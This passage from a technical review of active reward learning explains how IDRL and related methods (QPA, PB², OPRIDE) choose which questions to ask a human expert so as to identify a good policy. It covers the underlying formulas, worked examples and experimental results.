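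A tolerance helps by including good compromises. If the tray in the drinks example returned 9 instead of 3, it would still never be the best choice, but it would always be within 1 of the best. It would also have the highest expected return, because tea and coffee each average 5. IDRL trains its final policy on the mean reward, so it would choose the tray, even though Thompson sampling would never make it a candidate. But a tolerance doesn't save much computing. The agent needs the best return under each sampled reward function to measure how far a policy falls short, and it still needs a way to find the policies it tests.

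Wilde and colleagues compute all the candidate paths before asking the first question. In their driving experiments, they draw 200 weight vectors, find the best path for each, and keep this library throughout. Answers change only the probabilities of its entries. This makes each round fast, and an unlikely path stays available with a low probability. But fewer entries remain plausible as the agent learns. If each answer were error-free and ruled out half the entries, seven answers would leave only one or two of the 200. The agent would then have hardly any policies left to compare, even if many weight vectors outside the library still fitted the answers. In a separate navigation task with 19 unknown weights, the library held only 5 to 32 distinct paths for each pair of start and goal.

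### Every policy that could be best

The most inclusive definition uses no probabilities. *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (Regan and Boutilier, 2010) starts from a set of feasible reward functions, for example all those within known upper and lower bounds. A policy is nondominated if it is optimal for at least one reward function in the set, however unlikely that function is. "Stay" is therefore nondominated as long as the bay could be worth less than 7.5.

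The πWitness algorithm finds all plausibly optimal policies. It takes a policy from its list, changes the action in one state, and uses linear programming to look for a feasible reward function under which the changed policy beats every policy on the list. If one exists, the algorithm adds the best policy for that reward function to the list. The list is complete when no such reward function exists for any single change to any listed policy.

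For example, suppose the list contains only "stay". One possible change is to visit the loading bay once and then go to the workshop. This returns $b/2 - 2.75$, which is more than the 1 from "stay" if $b$ is above 7.5. If such values are feasible, the algorithm picks one, solves for the best policy under it, and adds that policy, "shuttle", to the list.

The number of policies depends much more on the number of independent reward parameters than on the number of states. Regan and Boutilier ran the algorithm on random problems with 64 states and averaged the results over 20 problems of each kind.

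| Reward parameters | Nondominated policies | Time to find them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 second |
| 4 | 10 | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

The agent can do this search before it asks anything. Regan and Boutilier, in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, start with some of the plausibly optimal policies and revise this set during questioning. Each answer rules out some reward functions, so they remove the policies that are no longer optimal for any remaining reward function and replace them with new ones.

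Because the method treats answers as hard constraints, it is vulnerable to mistakes. If the expert wrongly says that the bay is worth at least 8, the method rules out "stay", and further correct answers can't restore it. A Bayesian agent would only lower the probability that "stay" is optimal. The definition also treats a policy that is best in only a small part of the feasible set the same as one that is best almost everywhere.

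### When the best policy is missing

Lindner and colleagues point out that resolving the differences between candidate policies identifies an optimal policy only if the candidate set contains one. If it doesn't, the consequences depend on whether the set can change.

Suppose a robot can finish in one of three rooms, and its fixed set of candidate policies contains only those for the first two. It has learned that these rooms are worth exactly 1 and 0. Its belief about the third room still has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, because no question that compares the two candidates concerns that room. The robot is certain about the difference in value between its candidates, so it would stop asking questions under a convergence test based on that difference. It chooses the first room, although the third is better with probability 0.16. If the robot instead drew five new policies from its current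 posterior, the set would include the third room's policy with probability 0.58. With three such sets, the probability that at least one includes it is 0.93.

Leaving a policy out of the candidate set does not always lead to a bad result. IDRL uses the candidates only to choose questions, so if the third room had a posterior mean of 1.5, the final policy would go there even though no candidate did. The set may also contain a close substitute. Suppose that under every feasible reward function, some policy in an incomplete set comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best return. Regan and Boutilier prove that the policy their method chooses then has a worst-case regret at most $2\varepsilon$ above the lowest achievable. In problems with 256 states and six reward parameters, 500 policies were enough to compute the lowest achievable worst-case regret to within 2%. Drawing five candidates at random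 does not guarantee such a bound.

Redrawing doesn't help much if the posterior is overconfident. Suppose "shuttle" has a mean lead of 2, with a standard deviation that should be 2 but is 1 in the agent's posterior. "Stay" is then best with probability 0.16, but the agent's posterior gives it only 0.02. The agent's five-draw sets contain both policies 11% of the time instead of 58%. Neural reward models are a particular concern because their uncertainty estimates are often unreliable.

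### When the solver is poor

Thompson sampling assumes that the agent can find the best policy for each reward function it draws, and the theoretical analysis by Pace and colleagues also assumes no optimisation error. Real solvers often fall short of this. Wilde and colleagues found that their optimiser for the driving task sometimes returned suboptimal paths, so they added a lookup table of precomputed paths and used a stored path whenever it did better than the new one under the current weights. Lindner and colleagues did the same for driving. This takes little computation, but it only helps when the table already contains a better path.

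A bad candidate policy can make IDRL waste questions, because IDRL compares the two candidates whose difference in return is most uncertain, whatever the expected size of that difference. Suppose two good candidates have the same expected return, and the difference between their returns has a standard deviation of 1. A third candidate, produced by a failed optimisation, visits unfamiliar states. Its expected return is 10 lower than that of either good candidate, and the difference has a standard deviation of 3. It has about a 1 in 2,300 chance of beating a given one of them, but IDRL will still select a pair that includes it and choose the next question to compare that pair. The agent could avoid this by first removing candidates that are almost certainly worse than the current best policy.

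A policy that the solver never finds can't become a candidate, however many reward functions the agent draws. This may matter little if the same solver also trains the final policy, since the agent couldn't have used answers about the missing policy anyway. It matters more when the final policy can learn behaviour that the candidates miss. In the deep version of IDRL, the main policy and each candidate all train for ten million steps in total, but a candidate switches to a newly drawn reward function every 100,000 steps, whereas the main policy always trains on the current mean estimate. If that estimate changes slowly, the main policy may learn behaviour that no candidate has yet shown, and the agent won't have taken that behaviour into account when choosing its questions.

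## Which question best separates the plausibly optimal policies?

IDRL scores a question by how much the agent expects to learn from the answer about the difference in return between two candidate policies. Lindner and colleagues introduce the idea with a robot that collects food for a person in a small gridworld containing a cherry, a pear, an apple and some corn. The robot has only four steps and cannot pass through walls. More food is always better, but the robot doesn't know how much the person likes each item and can ask for ratings.

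Two policies are plausibly optimal. Both collect the cherry and neither collects the pear, but one also collects the apple and the other the corn:

$$G(\pi_1) - G(\pi_2) = \big[r(\text{cherry}) + r(\text{apple})\big] - \big[r(\text{cherry}) + r(\text{corn})\big] = r(\text{apple}) - r(\text{corn})$$

The cherry's reward cancels and the pear's never appears. If the ratings are exact, the robot can choose the right policy after two questions. A robot designed to learn every reward equally well would ask four.

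### The case against learning the whole reward

Ellis and colleagues make a similar argument about reward parameters. Entropy counts uncertainty about every parameter equally, so the expert can be asked as many questions about a parameter that affects only a few unusual trajectories as about one that affects nearly all of them. If a delivery robot is equally unsure how much its customers mind wet parcels and how much they mind tyre tracks in snow, choosing questions by their information about the reward gives both the same priority, even in a town where it snows once a year.

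This criterion also does not account for where the agent will use the reward. A designer may collect answers in simulation and then deploy the learned reward on a real robot, whose trajectories will be different. Ellis and colleagues therefore let the designer specify which aspects of the learned reward must be correct, such as its ranking of trajectories typical of deployment.

Bajgar and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for demonstrations. Once an agent knows that one action returns less than another in some state, it will choose the better one and may not need more precise rewards there. They use different acquisition functions for learning the reward and for finding a good policy. *Which Rewards Matter?* (2025) uses no reward model. It studies which states in recorded behaviour are worth labelling, based on how much the labels improve the resulting policy.

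Choosing queries to maximise information about the reward can still work much better than choosing them at random. It did in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where an agent chose demonstration queries for a lunar landing task, and so did trying to reduce the risk of regret. Information about the reward is also simpler to compute, because the agent doesn't need candidate policies and so doesn't have to solve a planning problem between questions.

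### Why not ask which policy is optimal?

If only the policy matters, the agent could ask the question that maximises $I(\pi^*; y \mid q, D)$, the information the answer gives about which policy $\pi^*$ is optimal. Lindner and colleagues consider this and reject it for two reasons.

To measure how much a question would reveal about the best policy, the agent would need a probability for every possible policy, and even small tasks can have far too many policies to list. Sampling reward functions helps, but in a task with continuous actions, almost every sampled reward function may have a slightly different best policy. Knowing the best policy then amounts to knowing which reward function the agent drew, so the criterion again measures information about the reward.

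The other reason is that the criterion ignores how much the policies differ in return. Suppose a robot can bring its owner tea or coffee, in a blue or a white mug, which makes four policies. Its belief about tea's return minus coffee's is Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. Its belief about the blue mug's return minus the white mug's is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01. The owner can state either difference exactly.

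| Question | Information about which policy is optimal | Expected regret from not asking |
|---|---|---|
| How much better is tea than coffee? | 0.63 bits | 0.083 |
| How much better is the blue mug? | 1 bit | 0.004 |

A robot trying to identify the optimal policy asks about the mugs first, although that answer is worth only about a twentieth as much. *Deciding What to Learn* (2021) discusses a related trade-off for agents that learn by acting, where finding a good enough action takes fewer bits than finding the best one. This robot needs 1.63 bits to identify the best policy, but only 0.63 if either mug is acceptable.

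Seeking information about the best action has worked well in other settings. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, study agents that earn rewards while they learn. At each step, their agent minimises the ratio of its squared expected regret to the information it gains about the optimal action. This discourages the agent from taking actions with high expected regret that reveal little. In Lindner and colleagues' setting, asking a question causes no regret of this kind, so the ratio would not steer the robot away from the mugs.

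### The two steps

With its small set of candidates $\Pi_c$, IDRL avoids listing all policies, and it takes account of return by measuring uncertainty about differences in return. It begins by choosing the pair of candidates whose difference in return has the highest entropy:

$$\pi_1, \pi_2 \in \arg\max_{\pi, \pi' \in \Pi_c} H\big(G(\pi) - G(\pi') \mid D\big)$$

It then chooses the question with the most information about that difference:

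$$q^* \in \arg\max_{q} I\big(G(\pi_1) - G(\pi_2);\, y \mid q, D\big)$$

When all four policies are candidates, the tea robot picks a pair that differs in both drink and mug. The difference between their returns has a variance of 1.0001. An answer about the drinks reduces this to 0.0001, while an answer about the mugs reduces it only to 1, so the robot asks about the drinks.

The size of the differences between policies matters only when IDRL chooses the pair to compare. Multiplying a quantity by a constant doesn't change the information gain about it, so a question gets the same score whether the two policies differ by hundredths or by hundreds.

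The choice of pair depends on the size of the possible differences in return only if the belief is continuous. The entropy of a continuous quantity rises as its distribution spreads out, but the entropy of a discrete one depends only on the probabilities. If one pair of policies differs by either −1 or 1 and another by either −100 or 100, all equally likely, both differences have an entropy of 1 bit. An agent that treats a handful of sampled reward functions as its whole belief should therefore compare variances. Lindner and colleagues' implementations use a Gaussian belief, which is continuous, so the problem doesn't arise.

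### The formula for Gaussian beliefs

With a Gaussian belief, the agent can compute both steps exactly. Let $v = f_{\pi_1} - f_{\pi_2}$ be the difference between the two policies' visitation frequencies. Return is the sum of visitation frequencies times rewards, so the difference in return is

$$\Delta = G(\pi_1) - G(\pi_2) = v^\top r$$

A weighted sum of jointly Gaussian quantities is itself Gaussian. If the rewards have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, then

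$$\Delta \sim \mathcal{N}\big(v^\top \mu,\; v^\top \Sigma\, v\big)$$

The entropy of a Gaussian depends only on its variance:

$$H(\Delta) = \frac{1}{2} \ln\big(2\pi e\, \mathrm{Var}[\Delta]\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the number 3.14..., not a policy. Natural logarithms give entropy in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Because the logarithm is an increasing function, the pair with the highest entropy also has the largest variance.

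For the second step, the entropy of $\Delta$ before the answer is the same for every question, so the best question is the one that leaves the smallest variance. Let $c$ hold the question's weight for every state, with zeros for states it doesn't mention. The GP update gives

$$\mathrm{Var}[\Delta \mid q] = v^\top \Sigma\, v - \frac{(v^\top \Sigma\, c)^2}{c^\top \Sigma\, c + \sigma_n^2}$$

This is the same whatever the answer, so the score is

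$$I(\Delta; y \mid q) = \frac{1}{2} \ln \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\Delta]}{\mathrm{Var}[\Delta \mid q]} = -\frac{1}{2} \ln\big(1 - \rho^2\big)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between $\Delta$ and the answer. In other words, IDRL asks the question whose answer correlates most strongly, positively or negatively, with the difference in return.

With only two candidates, therefore, information about which one is better would rank the questions in the same order, because an answer more strongly correlated with a Gaussian difference gives more information about both its size and its sign. The two criteria can rank questions differently only with at least three candidates, as in the tea example.

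How well rating a state separates two policies depends on the difference in how often they visit it, not on their total visits. Suppose the warehouse robot doesn't know any of its three rewards, and its beliefs about them are independent, each with a variance of 1. With a noise variance of 0.25, rating the workshop gives 0.36 nats of information about the difference between "stay" and "shuttle", rating the loading bay gives 0.13, and rating the dock gives 0.03. The dock gives the least because the two policies visit it almost equally often, even though it is the state they visit most in total.

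### The food example in numbers

Suppose the food robot's rewards also have independent variances of 1 and the noise variance is again 0.25. The difference in return, apple minus corn, then has a variance of 2. The table compares IDRL's score with two alternatives, all in nats.

| Question | Variance of the difference afterwards | Information about the difference | Information about the two returns jointly | Information about the whole reward |
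|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate the cherry | 2 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| Rate the apple | 1.2 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| Rate the corn | 1.2 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| Rate the pear | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Compare the apple with the corn | 0.22 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Compare the cherry with the pear | 2 | 0 | 0.18 | 1.10 |

Scoring questions by how much they reveal about the whole reward doesn't distinguish between the four ratings, or between the useful comparison and the useless one. Scoring them by what they reveal about the two policies' returns, taken together, rules out the pear but still scores the cherry as high as the apple. The cherry's rating reveals how good both policies are, but it raises or lowers both estimates by the same amount, so it doesn't show which policy is better. Lindner and colleagues therefore chose to target the difference between the returns.

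Comparing the apple with the corn gives 1.10 nats if the person reports how much better one is. If the person only names the better item, and judges the difference with a Gaussian error of the same variance, the comparison gives about 0.45 nats, which is still more than any single rating gives about the difference.

A question about the cherry can be useful. If the robot thinks that people who like cherries tend to like apples, with a covariance of 0.5 between the two rewards, then rating the cherry gives 0.05 nats of information about the difference between the apple's and the corn's rewards. If the cherry's reward were correlated equally with the corn's reward too, the effects would cancel and the score would be zero.

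### The algorithm

IDRL needs a pool of candidate questions, a Bayesian model of the reward and any reinforcement learning algorithm. It runs as follows:

1. Start with an empty record of answers $D$, an initial set of candidate policies and a prior over reward functions.
2. Repeat steps 3 to 8 until the agent has used up its questions or passes a convergence test.
3. Compute the entropy of the difference in return for every pair of candidates, and pick the pair with the highest.
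4. Compute how much information each question in the pool gives about that difference, and pick the best question.
5. Ask the expert.
6. Use the answer to update the posterior over reward functions.
7. Add the question and the answer to $D$.
8. Optionally, draw new candidate policies from the updated posterior.
9. When the loop ends, take the mean of the posterior as the reward function.
10. Train a policy on this reward function and return it.

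Suppose the food robot can only ask for ratings, its prior gives every item a mean of 5, and it keeps the same two candidate policies throughout. In the first round, the apple and the corn tie at 0.26 nats, and the robot happens to ask about the apple. The person rates it 6, which raises its mean to 5.8 and cuts its variance to 0.2. In the second round, the corn scores 0.55 nats and the apple only 0.04, so the robot asks about the corn. If the person rates it 5.3, its mean becomes 5.24. The apple's mean is now 0.56 higher than the corn's, and the difference between their rewards has a variance of 0.4, so the policy that collects the apple is better with probability 0.81. If the robot stops here, its final policy collects the cherry and the apple.

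The corn's score doubled after the robot asked about the apple, because a rating of the corn gives more information about the difference when the apple's reward is already fairly certain. If questions are instead scored by how much information they give about the whole reward, then with a fixed GP, earlier answers can only lower a later question's score. IDRL picks one question at a time, so it can undervalue questions that are useful mainly in combination.

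Steps 3 and 4 take relatively little computation in a small problem. Five candidates make only ten pairs, and the agent can compute $\Sigma v$ once and reuse it for every question in the pool. Training new candidates usually takes the most computation.

In the deep version of IDRL, $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the last layer's weights and $v$ is the difference in expected features. This version asks several of the highest-scoring comparisons together instead of one at a time. All of them address the same pair of policies, and the algorithm does nothing to prevent near-duplicates. Bıyık and Sadigh found that filling a batch this way works poorly.

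### What the choice of pair overlooks

IDRL ignores the mean difference in return when it chooses a pair of policies, so it can waste questions on a badly trained candidate. The same can happen with well-trained candidates. Suppose policies A and B have the same expected return, and the difference between their returns has a standard deviation of 1. Policy A's return exceeds that of a third policy, C, by 3 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5.

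| Pair | Mean difference | Standard deviation | Chance that A is worse | Expected regret from choosing A without asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| A and C | 3 | 1.5 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

IDRL prefers to ask about A and C, although about thirty times as much is at stake between A and B. The argument against learning the whole reward applies here too, because the agent already knows that A is almost certainly better than C, and a more precise estimate of the gap is unlikely to change its policy.

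Thompson sampling makes this mistake less common. Policy C is the best in at most 2.3% of draws, so at most 11% of five-policy sets contain it, and IDRL can't pick it in the other rounds.

This protection depends on fresh draws, because an agent that keeps its candidates for many rounds may still have C from when the posterior was wider. It is also weaker when there are many unlikely policies. Suppose the agent knows A's return exactly, and 50 other policies each trail it by 3 on average, with independent standard deviations of 1.5. At least one of them beats A in 68% of draws, so a typical candidate set contains several of them. The difference in return between any two of these policies has a standard deviation of 2.1, while the difference between A and either one has a standard deviation of only 1.5, so IDRL compares two of the unlikely policies with each other. If it asks the expert which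 of those two is better, the answer gives little information about whether either is better than A.

The choice of pair also doesn't depend on which questions the agent can ask. Suppose the difference between two candidates depends entirely on a dish that the person has never tasted and can't rate. If that dish's reward is independent of the other dishes' rewards, every available question scores zero and the agent picks one arbitrarily. The variance doesn't fall, so IDRL can choose the same pair again in the next round, even if the pool contains a question that would show which candidate in a different pair is better. An agent could avoid this by scoring every combination of pair and question and choosing the one that removes the most variance. Five candidates form ten pairs, so this would take about ten times as much scoring.

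### When the agent's actions make no difference

In the food example, the cherry is irrelevant because both policies collect it. In larger environments, many states are irrelevant because the agent cannot control how often it visits them. Lindner (2023) illustrates this with two small environments, Chain and Junction, in *Algorithmic Foundations for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

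Chain has 20 states in a row, and the agent starts in a random one. In the first half, both actions move it one state to the right. In the second half, it can move left or right. Every policy therefore visits the early states equally often, apart from those next to the boundary, where the agent can step back. The early rewards cancel out of the difference in return between two policies, as the cherry's reward does.

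Some of the early states are still worth asking about, because the GP assumes that nearby states have similar rewards. The correlation between two states is 0.61 at a distance of three, 0.14 at six, and only 0.004 at ten. A rating of a state just before the boundary therefore gives some information about the states beyond it, while a rating of the first state gives almost none. IDRL accounts for this through the covariance $\Sigma$. Measuring information about the whole reward instead counts what an answer reveals about early and late states alike.

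In Junction, the agent moves along a corridor of 15 states to a fork, where it chooses between two paths of five states each. Once on a path, it moves randomly back and forth whatever action it takes. Every state on the lower path has a reward of 0.8. On the upper path, the rewards rise from 0.26 to 0.91 and average 0.62. The upper path contains the best state, but the agent can't stay there, so the lower path is the better choice.

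This misleads an agent that uses expected improvement, a common rule in Bayesian optimisation that favours questions likely to reveal a reward higher than the best one so far. The agent looks for the best single state, when it needs to know which path is better on average. In IDRL, the entries of $v$ are positive along one path and negative along the other, so the agent weighs each state by how much it contributes to the comparison between the paths.

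Lindner designed Chain and Junction to isolate specific reasons why IDRL should do well, so we can't infer from them how often real tasks have this structure. Over 30 random seeds, IDRL found better policies with fewer questions than the rival rules in both, whether it asked for ratings or comparisons. It usually estimated the reward across all states less accurately than the rival rules did, because it concentrated on the states that help identify the best policy.

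## Does aiming at policies save questions in experiments?

In most of the published tests, IDRL reached a good policy with fewer questions than rules that aim to learn the reward itself. The saving varied a lot between tasks, and IDRL needed much more computing. Lindner and colleagues ran the main experiments. Simulated experts answered every question, so these tests show how IDRL performs when the expert behaves as assumed.

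The researchers compared IDRL with random questions, with questions chosen to reveal the most about the whole reward function, and with expected improvement, which works only for ratings. In the smaller tasks, they also compared it with two earlier rules that take policies into account, maximum regret and expected policy divergence. They tried volume removal too, but it often got stuck.

### Gridworlds and driving

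Each gridworld was a 10 by 10 board with randomly placed walls and two objects of each of ten types. Every type had a random reward between −1 and 1, and the agent had to find the best object. It could ask for the reward of any cell, or ask which of two cells was better. Over 30 random seeds, IDRL found better policies with fewer questions than the other rules, for both kinds of question. Its estimates of the reward across the whole board were usually worse, but some rewards made no difference to the best policy, such as those of objects out of reach behind walls.

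IDRL had much less of an advantage in the driving task. The researchers drew 200 reward functions from the prior, found a policy for each, and let the agent ask for a comparison of any two policies, which made 19,900 possible questions. IDRL did best, but only slightly better than choosing questions for their information about the whole reward. Lindner and colleagues put this down to the task being simple. The reward had only five unknown weights, so there was little irrelevant detail to avoid learning. The pool of questions probably narrowed the gap too, because every question compared two policies that were each the best found for some reward function. Even a rule that ignored policies when choosing questions could only ask about these policies.

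IDRL's lead over maximum regret is weaker evidence than its lead over the other rules, because maximum regret did worse in these experiments than Wilde and colleagues had reported. Wilde and colleagues had not published their code, so Lindner and colleagues could not find out why.

### Twenty ratings in a corridor

IDRL's largest gains came in a task that the researchers designed themselves in MuJoCo, a physics simulator commonly used to test reinforcement learning. MuJoCo's standard locomotion tasks were too easy for a Gaussian process because their reward is proportional to forward speed. The researchers instead placed a simulated robot at one end of a corridor of 13 cells, and it had to move to a goal cell and stop there. One version used a swimming robot and the other a four-legged robot called Ant. The simulated expert rated short clips by how fast the robot was moving towards the goal.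 The clips came from a fixed, noisy policy that travelled the whole length of the corridor.

The table shows the average regret after 20 ratings. The last four rows differ in how often the agent drew new candidate policies.

| Rule for choosing questions | Regret, Swimmer | Regret, Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information about the whole reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Expected improvement | 12.0 | 17.5 |
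| IDRL, 20 sets of candidates | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, 4 sets | 2.8 | 5 |
| IDRL, 2 sets | 5.1 | 8 |
| IDRL, 1 set, drawn at the start | 7.6 | 12 |

The reward model had 39 weights, three for each cell, so 20 ratings could not determine them all. The other rules spread their questions along the whole corridor. IDRL's first questions were about clips near the starting position, because its candidate policies had not yet learned to go further, and later questions moved further along as the policies improved. Its estimate of the weights was not necessarily more accurate overall. The gap of about 10 points is probably larger than it would be elsewhere, because a reward with separate weights for each cell suits a method that learns only the part needed to choose a good policy.

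A full IDRL run took about 40 hours, compared with 2 to 3 hours for the other rules. Using a single set of candidates cut the time to about 20 hours for Swimmer and 10 for Ant, and regret was still lower than with any other rule. Four sets seem like a good compromise for Swimmer, where regret rose only from 2.4 to 2.8, but for Ant regret more than doubled. Much of the remaining time went into computing what each question would reveal about the difference in return.

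Whether this is worth it depends on who answers. The raters hired by Christiano and colleagues would take 25 to 42 minutes to give 500 extra answers, and few people would run a computer for another 37 hours to avoid that. The extra computing is easier to justify if each answer requires a laboratory test or an hour of a surgeon's time. It also depends on how long a policy takes to train. *Actively Learning Costly Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) argues that training several policies just to choose questions does not scale to tasks where agents take a long time to train.

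### Eight locomotion tasks

Lindner and colleagues tested the deep version of IDRL on eight standard MuJoCo tasks, such as making a simulated robot run, hop or balance a pole. In each task, a simulated expert answered 1,400 comparisons of 40-step clips. The agent asked a quarter of these before it began training its policy, when the candidate policies were still untrained and gave IDRL little basis for choosing questions. They scaled the scores so that a random policy would get 0 and a policy trained on the true reward would get 100, and averaged them over five seeds per task.

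On average, IDRL learned good policies significantly faster than choosing questions at random or for their information about the reward. It was clearly better on Hopper and about equal on Walker2d, but worse than random questions on a few tasks, including HalfCheetah. Poor tuning is unlikely to explain the HalfCheetah result, because that was the only task on which the researchers tuned their settings, including how often IDRL updated its candidates. IDRL took about 80 hours on one graphics processor, compared with about 20 for the other rules.

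IDRL also had the advantage of a larger pool of clips. It could choose clips of its three candidate policies as well as the main policy, while the other rules could choose only clips of the main policy. To separate the effect of the pool from that of the scoring rule, the researchers ran a version of IDRL that kept its scoring rule but used only the main policy's clips. Comparing this version with the other rules shows the effect of the scoring, and comparing it with full IDRL shows the effect of the larger pool.

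The larger pool helped in most tasks, but on Swimmer the restricted version did better. The researchers concluded that much of the variation between tasks might come from which questions are available to the agent. They did not report results for random questions from the larger pool, so we don't know how much random selection would gain just from having clips of several policies to draw on.

### A comparison by another team

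Yang and colleagues included IDRL in their tests of OPRIDE, their own method. The agents trained offline, from recorded trajectories. The tasks came from Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks such as pushing a block or opening a drawer, and from Antmaze, in which the four-legged robot finds its way through a maze. Each method could ask for only ten comparisons of 50-step clips. The table gives average scores over five seeds.

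| Method | Meta-World, ten tasks | Antmaze, six mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between reward models | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Random questions, with a correction for unreliable rewards | 25.0 | 51.7 |
| IDRL | 57.0 | 52.8 |
| OPRIDE | 65.3 | 56.8 |

On Meta-World, IDRL did almost twice as well as choosing questions by disagreement. It was ahead on 20 of the 24 tasks scored in the paper's appendix. In the mazes, however, it beat a method that asked random questions by only about one point.

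OPRIDE's lead over IDRL doesn't show that it asks better questions, because it also changes how the agent trains its policy, using a lower discount factor wherever the agent's value estimates disagree strongly. A separate test on seven Meta-World tasks kept the training method fixed and varied only the questions. Random questions gave an average score of 58, and questions on which the reward models disagreed gave 57. OPRIDE's own questions, which target disagreement about future return, gave 83. About two thirds of its gain over random questions came from two tasks, inserting a peg and sweeping, but it was ahead on all seven. This is good evidence for aiming at policies, although OPRIDE chooses questions by a different rule from IDRL's.

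There are two reasons for caution about the IDRL scores. First, Yang and colleagues describe IDRL as seeking information about the reward function, which is the approach IDRL was designed to replace. If they implemented it that way, the scores are for a different method. Second, scores in offline tests depend heavily on the recorded data. When the researchers set every reward to zero and trained on the same data, the resulting policies scored higher than IDRL on three of seven tasks. On the pushing task, the zero-reward policies scored 57.5, compared with 30.7 for IDRL with ten answers.

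The same paper reports a test with 15 people, who each made 50 comparisons in each of five Atari games. IDRL came second to OPRIDE in all five. But according to the paper, OPRIDE's rule selected the comparisons, so the result is weak evidence about how well people handle questions that IDRL would choose.

### Questions about behaviour the agent has abandoned

Many methods pick the comparisons their reward model is most uncertain about, but this often works hardly better than picking at random. In *LEMUR* (2026), which learns from several teachers with conflicting preferences, picking the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times larger than needed gave only a modest gain over random pairs. The amount of behaviour each question covered mattered much more.

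Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Many agents draw their questions from a replay buffer, a store of past experience that they reuse for training. Much of this experience comes from earlier policies, in situations that the current policy rarely reaches. Answers about those situations may improve the reward model on average, but they don't help the current policy improve.

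They first showed this with an agent that had to cross an empty square to reach a goal, using eight comparisons of five-step clips. Selecting clips at random and selecting them by disagreement both mostly yielded clips from places the current policy did not visit. Choosing at random among recent clips produced a better policy.

They then tested the idea on harder tasks with PEBBLE, a widely used method that chooses its questions by disagreement. On three simulated walking and running tasks from DMControl, they measured how likely the current policy was to produce the behaviour in each question. The likelihood was low for PEBBLE's questions. Drawing questions only from recent trajectories, with no other change to the method, raised this likelihood and considerably improved the policies.

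The full method, QPA, also takes half of the experience used to train the policy from recent trajectories, and it cuts each labelled pair of clips into 20 shorter pairs to get more training data. The table shows some of the results, with returns for the first four tasks and success rates for the last two. The simulated expert always preferred the clip with the higher true return.

| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | QPA | Trained on the true reward |
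|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 100 | 389 | 803 | 949 |
| Cheetah, running | 100 | 521 | 653 | 812 |
| Quadruped, walking | 1,000 | 491 | 670 | 925 |
| Humanoid, standing | 10,000 | 385 | 467 | 503 |
| Opening a drawer | 3,000 | 58% | 65% | 92% |
| Unlocking a door | 2,000 | 74% | 80% | 100% |

The evidence from DMControl is fairly strong, since QPA was ahead on all six tasks. On the three Meta-World tasks, it led by only 5 to 7 percentage points, and the standard deviation across runs was often around 40, so those results could easily be chance. Recent questions and recent training experience worked best together, so the choice of questions accounts for only part of the gains in the table.

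In one small test with real answers, two people labelled 100 comparisons of the running cheetah. QPA again did better than PEBBLE. The cheetah also ran more naturally than one trained on simulated answers, which sometimes rolled over because those answers were based only on forward speed.

### Recent behaviour or rival policies?

Hu and colleagues agree with the case for IDRL that an accurate reward model has little value in states that don't matter to the policy. But performance fell when they drew 20% or 50% of the questions from the whole replay buffer, and they recommend asking only about recent behaviour. IDRL instead asks about the differences between several policies, and the agent may not currently be following any of them.

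Asking only about recent behaviour can miss a better policy, as the warehouse robot shows. If the robot currently follows "stay", its recent clips show only the dock and the workshop, and comparing them cannot reveal that the loading bay is worth 9. The robot will keep choosing the worse policy unless it happens to wander into the bay. Hu and colleagues rely on the learning algorithm for this exploration, because it rewards the agent for acting somewhat randomly. When they removed that reward, performance dropped.

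Their theoretical argument has the same limit. Suppose the reward model is wrong by at most $\epsilon$ on average over the situations that the current policy visits, and the agent's estimate of future return adds an error of at most $\alpha$. They prove that the agent's estimate of the current policy's value is then wrong by at most

$$\frac{\epsilon}{1 - \gamma} + \alpha$$

on average over those situations. This shows that the agent can judge the policy it has. To decide whether another policy is better, it also needs to know the rewards in the states that the other policy would visit.

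The two findings may conflict less than they seem to, because "wider" means something different in each. A replay buffer holds old attempts, so random clips from it show valuable behaviour only by luck. IDRL trains its candidate policies to do well under reward functions that could still be true, so their clips are more likely to show behaviour that might be valuable. The survey by Kaufmann and colleagues lists data from the current policy, uncertainty and diversity among the factors that a good rule for choosing questions may need to include. None of these experiments directly compared IDRL with asking about recent behaviour.

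*PB²* (Driss, Davey and Akrour, 2025) provides the closest test. It trains three agents on one learned reward. The first only maximises that reward. The other two also get a bonus for visiting states from which a classifier can identify the agent, but only while their return is at least 90% of the first agent's. The expert then compares clips from different agents.

In one navigation task, PB² and QPA started with the same four answers, and both learned a reward that favoured the wrong corner. After 20 answers, QPA was still stuck there, while one of PB²'s agents had found a way to the goal. The average results favoured PB² less clearly. In a maze, QPA led by 31 to 19 after eight comparisons, but PB² led by 146 to 111 after 20. In the open navigation task, PB² did much better than QPA with four comparisons and slightly worse with ten. Each average comes from five runs, and the results varied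 widely between runs.

On DMControl tasks, PB² and QPA did about equally well when the simulated expert made no mistakes. When the expert instead answered at random whenever two returns were within 10% of each other, PB² reached a return of about 750 on the walking task and QPA about 400. PB² takes its clips from three distinct agents, which makes them easier to tell apart than clips from one agent, so the expert had to guess less often.

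Driss and colleagues also tried a version that generates candidates more like IDRL does. They removed the bonus and gave each agent its own reward model from an ensemble, as a form of Thompson sampling. On the DMControl tasks, this version performed much like QPA. The reward models had become so similar that the agents behaved alike, and the expert was again comparing near-identical clips. The deep version of IDRL samples from a Gaussian over the last layer instead of an ensemble, so it may not fail in the same way. But it also has no bonus for being different, so its candidates can only differ as much as the reward functions it samples.

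## Should a question be valued by information or by better decisions?

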